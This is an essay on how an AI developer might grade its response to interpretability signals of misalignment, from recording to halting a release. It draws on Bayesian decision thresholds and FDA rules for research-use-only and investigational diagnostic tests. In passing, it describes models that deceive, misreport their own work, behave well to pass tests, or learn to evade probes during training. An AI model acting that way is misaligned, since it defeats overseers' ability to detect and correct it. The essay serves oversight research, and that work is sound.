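# Graded obligations for interpretability signals at different stages of validation

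## What an interpretability signal is and when it justifies action

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between a prompt and an answer. It began as research into how neural networks work. AI developers now also use it as a safety check, because some of its findings bear on whether a model is misaligned (roughly, disposed to act against what people intend). An interpretability signal is a reading relevant to misalignment that comes from the model's internal computation rather than its outputs.

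Few of the methods behind these signals have known error rates. Suppose a developer finds, shortly before a release, that an internal pattern associated with deception is active in its new model. The model may be dangerous, or the method may have produced a false positive, and the developer often cannot tell which. If every such reading stopped a release, false alarms would soon give developers a reason to stop looking, but ignoring readings until the method was perfect would make them useless for years. One solution is to grade the obligation by how well the method has been validated. The developer would have to investigate further after a signal from a weakly validated method, while a signal from a mature one could stop a deployment. Medical regulation already has similar rules, such as labels that keep research tests out of diagnosis and requirements that a second method confirm an investigational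 result. Any such scheme depends on how probable misalignment must be before halting is better than continuing, and on how much one reading can change the estimated probability of misalignment.

### Looking inside a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines it more narrowly, as a system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. Its example is a model whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the model has the information to know they are wrong. Observing behaviour may never show whether a model is misaligned in this way, because a misaligned model could behave well in order to pass its tests.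 The argument for examining a model's internals is that the computation behind honest and deceptive behaviour should differ even when the outputs are the same.

Researchers mostly look at activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Anyone who has the model can easily record them, but interpreting them is hard. Researchers commonly use three tools to do this.

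A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. To train one, researchers label a set of examples (as honest or deceptive, say) and record the model's activations on each. This requires a concept that is already defined well enough to label, and the probe finds only correlations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a probe can succeed on activations that the model never uses to produce its output. They conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which they then have to test with other methods.

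Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, smaller network to convert the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is called a feature. People or other models name each feature, for example "deception", after reading the texts on which it is most active. The name is a guess, and the rebuilding loses information. In 2024, researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with ones rebuilt from a list of 16 million features, and the model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

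Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs and watching what changes. If adding the supposed deception pattern makes the model deceive, and removing it makes the model stop, the pattern can affect whether the model deceives. Shah and colleagues therefore give little weight to purely correlational techniques and much more to techniques backed by causal tests. But in April 2025 they judged that interpretability was still very far from providing the confidence needed to decide on deployment.

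A weak method can still be useful. As Sharkey and colleagues note, it may be hard to separate features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that produce it, but a method that flags both will still catch the mechanisms. It will presumably also give false positives, such as when a model is summarising a spy novel. These are tolerable when developers use the method to decide what to investigate, but much less so when they use it to decide whether to release a model.

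### If-then commitments and the four duties

The usual way to tie safety evidence to action is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky describes in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. In his main example, the "if" is a tripwire capability, the ability to advise a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. Part of the appeal is political, since people who disagree about when the capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can sign the same commitment.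 Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that the duty starts when tests suggest the capability is near.

Developers' published safety policies typically take this form, with a capability as the condition. A commitment can also be about misalignment. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical one from 2020, under which AI development pauses if an AI exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and argues that models have since met the condition. But behaviour that looks deceptive or misaligned may not be. Capability tests go wrong too (poor prompting can hide an ability, and memorised answers can fake one), but a model that walks a tester through a task has shown fairly directly that it can do the task. A probe reading only changes the probability that a model is misaligned. With evidence like that, a range of responses makes more sense than a single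 one.

Four duties cover most of the possible responses to a signal, from least to most demanding. Recording a signal means writing down the reading, the method and its settings, the model and the conditions, so that others can check it later. Investigating means looking for evidence that would settle the matter. The best such evidence is confirmation by a second method whose errors are largely independent of the first method's. Restricting means keeping the model in use under tighter limits, such as fewer users or no unsupervised access to tools. Halting means stopping or withdrawing the deployment until someone has resolved the signal. Each duty includes the less demanding ones.

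Shah and colleagues discuss similar responses for monitors that watch a deployed model's actions. They argue that shutting a system down is so disruptive that it would require extremely high precision (the share of flags that are correct), which they doubt monitors can reach. In most cases they would have even an extremely confident flag trigger an audit, except in deployments where a fast response is critical. This looks right as a default for today's methods, but it leaves open how much precision would be enough to justify a shutdown.

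### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of true cases, here misaligned models, that a test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound models that it flags by mistake. Specificity, the more common figure in medicine, is 100% minus the false-positive rate. Most probes return a score, so somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the cutoff catches more misaligned models but also flags more sound ones, as McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) explained for medical tests. A sensitivity figure therefore means very little without its false-positive rate.

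The developer wants to know something else, namely how probable it is that a flagged model really is misaligned. That depends on a third number, the base rate, which is the share of such models that are misaligned before anyone runs the test. Bayes' rule combines the three:

probability of misalignment given a flag = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)]

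When the base rate of misalignment is low, even a small false positive rate means that most flags fall on sound models. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* shows this with real detectors.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) is about software that watches AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken them over. One detector ranked attacked runs above clean ones 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of runs, it produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended on the kind of clean run. It was 11.7% against ordinary benign runs and 3.9% against harder ones, which the detector flagged more often. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that judge whether another model is hiding an intention. Their precision falls sharply when only 5% of cases involve a hidden intention.

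### The probability at which halting pays

Doctors have a standard way to think about this problem. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the estimated probability of disease. The physician does nothing if the probability is below the lower threshold and treats without further testing if it is above the upper one. Another test is worth its risks only if the probability falls between them.

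Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works through a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. An untreated clot carries a 10% risk of death, and treatment cuts that to 2%. Treating a patient who has no clot carries a 1% risk of fatal bleeding. Treatment therefore lowers the risk of death by 8 percentage points if there is a clot and raises it by 1 if there is not, and the two balance when the probability of a clot is 11.1%. A near-certain test is available, but it carries a 0.2% risk of death. Once Habbema adds that option, the physician should do nothing when the probability of a clot is below 2.5%, test between 2.5% and 80%, and treat above 80%. The range for testing is wide because the test is accurate and fairly safe.

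The same derivation works for halting a model. Let p be the probability that the model is misaligned. Let B be the gain from halting a misaligned model, compared with letting it run, and C the cost of halting a sound one. Halting then gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its expected advantage over carrying on is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is zero when pB = (1 − p)C, which gives the action threshold

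p* = C ÷ (C + B)

Above p*, halting is the better choice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version of the same formula as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of needless treatment. Written this way, the formula shows that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. If the benefit of halting a misaligned model is nine times the harm of halting a sound one, the threshold is 10%, and if the two are equal, it is 50%. Restriction has its own threshold, with smaller values of B and C. That threshold is lower than the one for halting when a restriction prevents much of the harm from a misaligned model and does little harm if the model is sound.

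Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the probability and the stakes must be independent of each other. If a disease is defined by the very outcome that the treatment should prevent, that outcome is counted twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. The narrower definition of misalignment, which requires that the system knowingly causes harm, seems prone to this mistake. The definition by propensity is safer because p is then the chance that the model has the disposition, and B is the average harm that a halt would avert if the model has it.

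### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 1% of models at this stage of development are misaligned, and a probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 are misaligned, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound models. So 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, are misaligned.

If C is 20 and B is 80, in whatever units the developer uses, the halt threshold is 20 ÷ (20 + 80), or 20%. The flag has raised the probability of misalignment fifteenfold, but that probability is still below the threshold, so the flag justifies only inquiry.

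Suppose the developer has a second test that is slightly worse than the probe, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and that the two tests' errors are independent. Run on the 585 flagged models, it flags 72 of the 90 misaligned ones and about 50 of the 495 sound ones. A model that both tests flag has about a 59% chance of being misaligned, far above the threshold. If the second test is negative, the chance drops to about 4%.

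Suppose the staff time and delay for the second test amount to a loss of 2 units. Testing first, and halting only on a positive result, then has an expected value of 64p − 2(1 − p) − 2. That beats doing nothing when p is above about 6%, and it beats halting at once when p is below about 47%. Having a decent second test therefore raises the threshold for an immediate halt from 20% to 47%, because testing first may avoid halting a sound model. The flagged model, at 15%, is well within the range where the second test is worth running. An unflagged model is well below it, so testing every model would be wasteful. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses the same design to monitor conversations, where a probe that needs little compute reads all of them and passes the uncertain ones to a check that needs more.

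This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that waiting for the second result does little harm. That assumption is usually fair before release. If the model is already in use and could do damage in the meantime, the expected damage counts as a drawback of testing, and the zone shrinks. A temporary restriction can limit that damage.

### What validation changes

The developer usually does not know the probe's error rates, contrary to the assumption so far. A false-positive rate measured on one set of data may be far off on another. For one family of probes that detect harmful requests, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 29% to 42% on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

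If the base rate stays at 1% and the sensitivity at 90%, but the false-positive rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the same flag gives a probability of about 8%. Validation can change that probability even though the model and the reading stay the same. If it shows that the false-positive rate is 1%, the probability rises to about 48%, which easily exceeds the 20% threshold and narrowly exceeds the 47% one, so the flag justifies a halt on its own. If the rate turns out to be 20%, the probability falls to about 4%, which is too low even for the second test, and the developer need only record the flag.

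When the developer is unsure whether a flag means 48% or 4%, the combined estimate is 8% rather than the midpoint of 26%, because a noisy probe goes off far more often than a precise one. A flag is therefore evidence that the probe is noisy, and about eleven in twelve flags would come from the version with the 20% rate. Averaging an optimistic and a pessimistic view of a method will overstate what its flags are worth, and here it would have mistakenly put the estimate above the developer's threshold for halting.

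Even a little validation would make a large difference in this toy case. If the developer ran the probe on twenty models that it knew to be sound, and the probe flagged none of them, the probability for the flagged model would rise from 8% to about 42%. Researchers can learn something about sensitivity by building a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. But measuring a false-positive rate requires models known to be sound, and certifying that a capable model has no hidden flaw is much harder.

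The false-positive rate in the formula should be the rate for the whole procedure, not just for a single transcript, and the procedure includes the rule for how many flagged transcripts it takes to flag a model. A probe that wrongly flags one transcript in a thousand will almost certainly flag at least one of ten thousand transcripts, even if the model is sound.

### Where the model breaks

The base rate is the least reliable input. With a base rate of 0.1%, the flag in the example gives a probability of about 2%, and with 10% it gives about 67%. The same reading from the same well-understood probe could therefore justify anything from a note in the file to an immediate halt. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the same effect for defences against deceptive callers and messages. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has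 a precision of 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack, and 8.3% when it is one in a thousand. The paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, since they are rarely known precisely. Attacks are at least common enough to count, but there is no such population of misaligned frontier models. The "1%" in the example is therefore a judgement, and informed people would choose very different figures.

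They would also dispute how much weight to give the possible harms. This is unsettled in medicine too. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, there is no consensus on how best to determine a treatment threshold, which shifts with the weight that individual clinicians and patients give to risks and benefits. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave case descriptions to 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the threshold model predicts, but a version of the model that included intuition and regret fitted their choices better than the plain calculation did.

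Habbema suggests computing the threshold for every ratio that a reasonable person might defend. If the benefit of treating a clot is between 5 and 15 times the risk, the threshold is between 6% and 16%, and the decision is difficult only for patients whose probability of a clot falls in that range. A similar calculation would help a developer. If its critics and its managers put B at anywhere from 2 to 9 times C, the halt threshold runs from 33% down to 10%. They will disagree about whether to halt on the single flag, at 15%, but they should all accept a halt at 59%. The method fails at the extremes. Someone who thinks that releasing a misaligned model is 99 times worse than halting a sound one has a threshold of 1%, which the assumed base rate already meets. For that person, the model should stay halted until evidence clears it, and a positive signal doesn't change the decision.

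Who sets the ratio matters too. A developer bears most of C itself, in lost revenue and time, while much of B goes to other people. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers currently bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. A developer that counted only its own gains and losses would set its threshold too high, even if its arithmetic were correct. That is a reason to fix thresholds before a signal appears, and probably to let someone outside the company see them.

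The last weak point is the second test, because the jump from 15% to 59% depends entirely on its errors being independent of the probe's. Two methods that read the same activations may well go wrong on the same models. If the second test wrongly flags 10% of sound models overall but 60% of the sound models that the probe also wrongly flagged, two positive results give a probability of just under 20%, which is too low to justify a halt. A second method that uses different evidence should do better. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* offers some support for this, since probes and monitors that read the text made different types of errors there. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026), however, monitors' errors converge as the monitors become competent enough to deploy.

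Training can also make a test unreliable. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops flagging it, the training may have fixed the problem, or it may have taught the model to misbehave in a way the probe doesn't detect. Shah and colleagues therefore advise using different techniques for assurance than for training. A second test that was used in the model's training is a poor choice for confirmation, even if its error rates looked good beforehand.

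## Research-use-only labels on diagnostic tests

US law lets companies sell diagnostic tests whose error rates nobody has established, as long as they do not sell them for diagnosis. These products form the lowest tier in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) regulatory system. They are in much the same position as an interpretability probe with an unknown false-positive rate.

### What the label exempts and what it forbids

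The research-use-only tier comes from one paragraph of federal regulation, 21 CFR 809.10(c)(2)(i), in the FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Products for Human Use* (2014). In vitro tests examine specimens from the body, such as blood or saliva. To qualify for the tier, a product must be in the laboratory research phase of development, its maker must not represent it as an effective diagnostic, and all its labelling must carry the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures."

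In return, the maker is exempt from most of the usual rules. An ordinary diagnostic test has an insert stating its intended use, the substances known to interfere with it and the results to expect in various populations. Where applicable, the insert also gives the test's sensitivity and specificity, measured against a generally accepted method on specimens from normal and abnormal populations, with a summary of the data. A research-use-only product needs neither this information nor FDA review before sale. The FDA confirmed in a draft guidance, *Commercially Distributed In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2011), that the maker also doesn't have to follow the agency's quality rules for manufacturing. Two batches of the same kit may therefore perform differently.

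A condition of the exemption is that nobody should use the product to diagnose or manage patients. The FDA counts treatment decisions as diagnosis for this purpose. The restriction also covers negative results, so a doctor should not use such a test to confirm or rule out a cancer. The agency worries that doctors will trust results of unproven accuracy, and that patients will not know what kind of test produced them.

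Two kinds of product carry the label. Some are diagnostic tests in development, whose makers are still working out what to measure and how. Others are research tools that may never become tests, such as reagents for isolating a gene linked to a disease. A product already in studies comparing it with established tests belongs in the next tier, "investigational use only".

### How the FDA decides what a product is for

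A manufacturer could in principle put the research-use-only label on any test and sell it to hospitals. The FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013) is mostly about preventing this. It is nonbinding guidance that explains how the agency applies the binding statutes.

A research-use-only label does not by itself exempt a diagnostic test from any requirement. The exemption depends on the product's intended use, which the FDA judges by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The agency infers this intent from what the maker says and does, considering all the circumstances of distribution together, and what anyone privately had in mind matters little.

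Claims about a product are the most obvious evidence against its research-use-only label. An advertisement, product name or workshop talk counts against the label if it suggests that doctors could use the product for diagnosis. So do performance claims that imply clinical use, and instructions for interpreting a result clinically, such as what a high reading means for a patient. Instructions for operating the product, such as how to mix the reagents and how long to incubate them, are usually fine.

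Sales practices can also be evidence of how a maker intends its product to be used. The FDA gives the example of a company that makes only research-use products and whose sales force routinely calls on clinical laboratories that do no research. Technical support is the other main kind of evidence. General repairs are acceptable, but helping a laboratory validate the product for diagnosis suggests that the maker intends it for diagnostic use.

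If a company relabels a product it sold for clinical use as "research use only" but keeps selling it to the same laboratories in the same way, the new label is probably inconsistent with the company's intent. A company may also ask customers to certify that they will use the product only for research, but the certificates are only one factor and do not relieve the company of responsibility.

A product that fails this test can still be sold if it meets the requirements for the use its maker actually intends. If it has not met them, it is "misbranded" and "adulterated" under the statute, and selling it is illegal.

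### Makers who know how customers use their products

The 2011 draft went further by treating sales to a clinical laboratory as evidence of clinical intent if the maker knew, or had reason to know, that the laboratory used the product for diagnosis, and if the maker supported that use. A maker that learned of such use was supposed to stop those sales or meet the requirements for diagnostic products.

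Industry objected to the draft. According to RAPS's *FDA Removes Controversial Provision from Final Guidance on IVDs* (2013), a report from a society of regulatory professionals, critics thought it would dramatically expand the FDA's authority, from how companies market a product to how customers use it. A member of Congress introduced a bill to limit it. The final text dropped the passages about knowledge. In Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Article*, Bradley Thompson, a lawyer who represents diagnostics companies, welcomed the change and said the FDA had retreated from the idea "that you have to police your customers".

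A maker can apparently keep selling to a laboratory that it knows is diagnosing patients, provided it did not seek that business or help with it. This carries risk, though, because the final guidance still refers to the circumstances of a product's "distribution and use", and a later warning letter again cited a maker's knowledge as evidence.

There is a reasonable case for both versions of the rule. A maker cannot easily monitor every customer, and if the rule depends on what the maker knows, the maker has a reason not to ask how customers use the test. But if the rule ignores what the maker knows, the maker can profit from a use that its own label forbids.

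### How research products still reach patients

Most products that reach patients this way probably do so through laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of buying a finished test. The laboratory can buy a research-use-only kit, measure the kit's performance on its own specimens, and then report results to doctors. *FDA and RUO* (2024), a post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, calls this practice common in laboratories certified under CLIA, the federal law on clinical laboratories. Malone's *A New Chapter in FDA Regulation* reports that many laboratories do it and that the FDA has long condemned it.

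A laboratory that properly validates a research-use-only kit supplies the evidence that the maker never had to produce, so the practice is not always careless. But the duty to validate has moved from the maker to the laboratory, and the FDA has generally not reviewed the laboratory's validation.

In May 2024 the agency tried to close the gap by adding "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of in vitro diagnostic products. Laboratories that developed their own tests would have had to meet the requirements for device makers, in stages starting in May 2025. On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the rule, holding that it exceeded the FDA's authority. Papagiannopoulos's *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* describes the case as having sweeping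 implications for laboratories and patients. The agency did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). AABB, an association for blood banking and transfusion medicine, had opposed the rule because of its cost and its possible effects on innovation and patient care.

The FDA deleted the ten words on 19 September 2025 in *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025). In that document, the agency estimated that losing the rule would forgo benefits worth about $3.7 billion a year and save about $1.4 billion a year in costs. These are central estimates at a 7% discount rate. Their ranges overlap, and they exclude any effect on innovation. Still, the FDA's best guess was that the rule was worth having. The agency lost in court over whether it had the authority to issue the rule.

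A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a kit for diagnosis, unless an exemption applies. But a laboratory can buy the same kit for research and build its own diagnostic test around it without the FDA's permission, though it must still follow the federal rules for laboratories.

### The letters to Agena and DRG

The FDA has rarely taken enforcement action against makers. *FDA Warning Letter Is a Stark Reminder*, by the law firm Mintz, noted few agency actions in the decade after the guidance. Two recent warning letters show how the FDA applies the objective-intent test.

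*Agena Bioscience, Inc* (2024), an FDA letter of 21 March, concerned a panel that tests for mutations in colorectal tumours and the instrument that runs it. Both the products and the company's website carried the research-use statement in full. But an inspector had obtained a customer list showing shipments to clinical laboratories, and a company director had admitted selling to firms that analysed patient samples for diagnosis. The user guide explained how to interpret the panel's reports. The website advertised the detection of "clinically relevant variants" and carried a customer story about screening newborns. The company had also stopped selling an older, FDA-cleared test and now marketed only the newer instrument. The FDA concluded that the products were for clinical diagnosis despite the disclaimers.

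According to the letter, Agena told customers in June 2021, including a clinical hospital in Texas, that some batches of the panel lacked an ingredient in one well, which could produce false negatives for three of the mutations. It did not report the problem to the FDA. Such an error is a nuisance in a research study, but in a hospital it could make a patient's tumour appear to lack a mutation that it has.

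The second letter, the FDA's *DRG Instruments GmbH* (2025), has the same date as the Texas ruling. DRG sold a saliva test for the hormone cortisol in a diagnostic version and a research-use-only version. The FDA had cleared a diagnostic version in 2005, but DRG later changed the antibody and narrowed the measuring range. In 2017, the FDA warned DRG that these changes needed a new review. The research version had the same new antibody and narrower range. In the instructions for that version, DRG told people not to eat or brush their teeth for 30 minutes before giving a sample, which is advice for testing patients. DRG also claimed "Industry Leading Accuracy" on the website.

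DRG produced letters from some customers certifying that they knew the product was only for research. The FDA found strong signs on those customers' websites that they did clinical testing, and gave the letters little weight. It also moved to detain DRG's cortisol tests at the border.

In both cases, the agency compared the label with a record of what the company had done, much of which came from an inspection. No single piece of evidence decided either case.

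### An exploratory finding in a release decision

Suppose a developer's interpretability team trains a sparse autoencoder on a new model and finds a feature that is active in several transcripts where the model misreports its own work. The team reads forty texts and names the feature "concealment". Nobody has measured how often the feature is active in aligned models or inactive in misaligned ones.

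If this finding had research-use-only status, the team could use the feature to choose which transcripts to read, run steering experiments on it, train a probe to detect the same thing, and publish all of this with a clear statement of the method's status. The finding could not count as evidence in the decision to release the model. If the feature became active during pre-release testing, the team would record it, investigate by other means, and give the people making the decision only the results of those other methods.

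This fits the earlier arithmetic fairly well. After a flag from a poorly understood probe, the chance of misalignment was 8%, high enough to justify a second test (worthwhile above about 6%) but not a halt.

The research-use-only rule is an imperfect fit, because an 8% chance of misalignment is still evidence. If a developer judges the benefit of halting a misaligned model to be more than about twelve times the harm of halting a sound one, its halt threshold is below 8%, and a strict research-only rule would forbid it to act on its own estimate. A doctor who ignores a research test can often use an established one instead, but there is no established test for misalignment. The rule therefore seems too strict for alarming results, at least when the investigation can't be completed before the release date. A sensible exception would be to hold the release until the investigation is finished.

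The case for the rule is much stronger when the result is reassuring. Suppose 10% of models are misaligned, the method wrongly flags 5% of aligned models, and the feature stays inactive. If the method catches 90% of misaligned models, the probability of misalignment falls to about 1.2%, and the developer can reasonably skip the second test. If it catches only 20%, the probability falls to 8.6%, and the developer should still run the second test. A developer that doesn't know the method's sensitivity can't tell which case applies, and has a commercial reason to assume the first.

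Suppose the developer calls the method exploratory in its release document, but a page later cites the inactive feature as a reason to think the model is honest. Under the objective-intent test, the second statement determines the method's intended use. That use is diagnostic, despite the label, because the developer is offering the reading as reassurance.

The FDA's other kinds of evidence also have rough equivalents in interpretability. A cutoff below which a model "passes" is an instruction for clinical interpretation. Routinely sending the readings to the release committee resembles making sales calls to clinical laboratories. Tuning the method to give an answer in time for a launch looks like technical support for diagnosis. If a method has counted in past release decisions and the developer calls it exploratory only after an awkward reading, the developer resembles the company that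 changes the label and keeps its customers. A statement that the results "did not affect our decision" would have about the same value as DRG's certification letters.

The developer could keep using the method but, like the maker of a diagnostic product, would have to meet the standard for the use it had chosen. Here, it would have to publish the method's sensitivity and false-positive rate for that kind of model or withdraw the reassurance. If it treats an inactive feature as evidence for release, it would also have to treat an active one as evidence against. The simplest way to enforce this is to decide a method's status before anyone takes the reading.

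If mentioning an exploratory result creates obligations, cautious lawyers may advise developers to leave such results out of release documents, and outsiders would learn less. The 2013 guidance allows instructions for operating a product but not clinical interpretation, which suggests a similar line for developers. They could publish the reading, the method and the conditions freely, and take on the heavier duty only when they drew a conclusion about the model's safety. That line will sometimes be hard to draw. For example, "We saw no activation of this feature" is a description, but most readers will take it as a conclusion about safety if it appears in a chapter headed "Alignment".

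A harder problem is that developers mostly build these methods themselves and use them on their own models, which makes an interpretability method more like a laboratory-developed test than a kit. There is no sale at which a label has to appear and no customer list to inspect. There is also little room to argue over what the maker knows about its customers, because the maker and the customer are the same company, and it can hardly claim not to know how its own release committee uses a result. An outsider, however, would see only what the company publishes. To apply the objective-intent test properly, someone would need the release committee's briefing material and minutes, just as the FDA's inspector needed Agena's customer list.

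## Investigational tests and the rule that a second method must confirm

The research-use-only label keeps a test away from patients, but measuring how often the test is right eventually requires specimens from both sick and healthy people. US regulation has a middle tier for this stage, in which a laboratory may run an unproven test on human blood or tissue to measure its performance. Under the lightest rules, doctors may not use the result to diagnose anyone until an established method has confirmed it. This is probably the closest legal precedent for an interpretability signal that should prompt an investigation but cannot decide its outcome.

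### Exempt from the exemption

The rules for investigational devices are in Part 812 of the FDA's regulations (eCFR, *Investigational Device Exemptions*, 1980). An investigational device exemption lets a company ship an unapproved device for a clinical study. The company is excused from most of the rules for devices on the market and follows a set of rules for studies instead. Some studies of diagnostic tests pose so little risk that they don't need an investigational device exemption, and the FDA calls these studies "exempt".

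A test in an exempt study is labeled "For Investigational Use Only. The performance characteristics of this product have not been ..." A test in a study that needs the full exemption carries a caution that federal law limits the device to investigational use. The FDA's typical example of a study that uses the investigational-use-only label is one that runs a new test on archived or fresh specimens to determine how well the test performs.

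To be exempt, a diagnostic study must use the right label, and the testing must meet four conditions:

- It is noninvasive.
- It does not require an invasive sampling procedure that presents significant risk.
- It does not by design or intention introduce energy into a person.
- Nobody uses it as a diagnostic procedure without confirmation by "another, medically established diagnostic product or procedure".

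Ordinary blood draws and the use of samples left over from other care count as noninvasive, so most diagnostic tests easily meet the conditions about physical harm. The confirmation condition addresses a different danger, that someone will believe a wrong result.

### What counts as confirmation

The FDA's 2010 guidance *In Vitro Diagnostic (IVD) Device Studies* explains the confirmation condition. Doctors in a study must base treatment decisions for all participants on an established method, such as an approved test or a culture. The investigational result should not influence anyone's care before that method has given a diagnosis.

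The rule requires confirmation of negative results as well as positive ones. A patient who tests negative on the new test still needs the established test, because a false negative can do as much damage as a false positive. Confirmation must also come before treatment, so a doctor who starts treatment on the new result while waiting for the established one has broken the rule, even if the established test later gives the same result.

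Checking unflagged transcripts too makes the study more informative. Suppose a probe flags 585 of 10,000 transcripts, and a reliable second method finds deception in 90 of them. If the developer checks only the flagged transcripts, it learns the probe's precision but not its sensitivity. The probe caught 90% of the deceptive transcripts if there were 100 in total, but only 45% if there were 200. Checking a random tenth of the unflagged transcripts would usually distinguish these cases, since the sample would contain about one missed deceptive transcript in the first case and eleven in the second.

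The confirmation condition is incomplete as a precedent because it limits what people may do with a result but doesn't oblige anyone to follow it up. A laboratory could leave an alarming reading in a file and still comply. The rules for non-exempt studies come closer to a duty to investigate. If a device causes serious harm that the study plan did not foresee, the sponsor (usually the company developing the device) must evaluate it immediately. A scheme for interpretability would need rules against both basing decisions on an unconfirmed signal and ignoring it.

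### How much harm a wrong result could do

Once an unconfirmed result may affect someone's care, the study is no longer exempt, and its obligations depend on whether the device poses a "significant risk". For a diagnostic test, the FDA counts the risk as significant if misdiagnosis or mistaken treatment could threaten life, permanently impair a function of the body or permanently damage its structure. False positives can lead to needless invasive treatment, while false negatives can delay treatment and falsely reassure patients so that they aren't retested.

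The FDA's *Investigational IVDs Used in Clinical Investigations of Therapeutic Products* (2017), a draft guidance on tests in drug trials, adds that the question is whether serious harm could occur, not how likely it is. The size and phase of the trial do not in themselves change the answer.

The sponsor first decides whether the study poses a significant risk. An institutional review board, the ethics committee that must approve the study, then considers the sponsor's reasons. If the sponsor finds no significant risk but the board disagrees, the sponsor must report the board's finding to the FDA within five working days and cannot begin the study without the agency's approval. The FDA can also overrule both.

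| | Exempt | Non-significant risk | Significant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the result | Only after an established method confirms the diagnosis | May affect care if an error could not cause serious harm | May affect care even if an error could cause serious harm |
| Approval | Ethics board, if the data will support an FDA application | Ethics board | Ethics board and FDA |
| Informed consent | Generally required if the data will support an FDA application | Required | Required |
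| Reports under Part 812 | None | Unforeseen serious harm to the FDA and the board within 10 working days; progress to the board at least yearly | The same, plus progress and final reports to the FDA |

A sponsor whose study falls in the middle column doesn't have to tell the FDA about it. The agency relies on the board to notice if the sponsor has underestimated the study's risk, and boards may find this hard. According to RAPS, the gene-sequencing company Illumina complained that some descriptions in the 2017 draft were terse and didn't reflect how difficult these determinations can be.

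An application for the full exemption requires much more. The sponsor must submit a report of all earlier testing, including unpublished adverse findings. If the sponsor later concludes that an unforeseen effect presents an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the study within five working days of that conclusion and no later than 15 working days after first learning of the effect. It then needs permission from the board and the FDA to resume.

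### One assay in three cancer trials

Suppose a company has a new cancer drug that has severe side effects and seems to work only in tumours that make a certain protein. The company also has an unproven assay (a laboratory test) for the protein.

In an early trial, every patient gets the drug. The laboratory runs the assay afterwards on leftover tissue to see whether the patients who improved had the protein. No patient's treatment depends on the result, so the assay may well be exempt.

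The next trial sorts patients into protein-positive and protein-negative groups. Within each group, a random half of the patients get the drug and the rest get standard treatment. The assay now affects how the company organises the trial, but a patient has the same chance of getting the drug whatever the assay found. The FDA generally considers this use lower risk.

In the last trial, only protein-positive patients get the drug. A false positive now exposes someone to severe side effects with no expected benefit, possibly in place of a treatment that works. The assay has probably become a significant-risk device, and the company must have FDA approval before using it this way. The reagents and error rates may be the same as in the first trial, but the result now directs treatment.

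The category also depends on the patients' alternatives and the drug's side effects. A wrong result may harm patients less if they have no other effective treatment, and a false positive matters less if the drug has minimal side effects. The rules of some trials change as data come in, so an assay can start in a lower category and move up mid-trial. The company then needs FDA approval before continuing to use it.

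The FDA's *Investigational In Vitro Diagnostics in Oncology Trials* (2019) lets a sponsor developing a cancer drug and a test together take a shortcut by including the information about the test in its application to begin drug trials. The drug reviewers consult the device reviewers and give the test's risk category within the 30-day review of the drug application. If the risk is significant, the agency asks the sponsor to apply for a device exemption and wait for approval before starting. The shortcut is only for new applications, so a sponsor that changes the test's role in an existing programme has to use another route.

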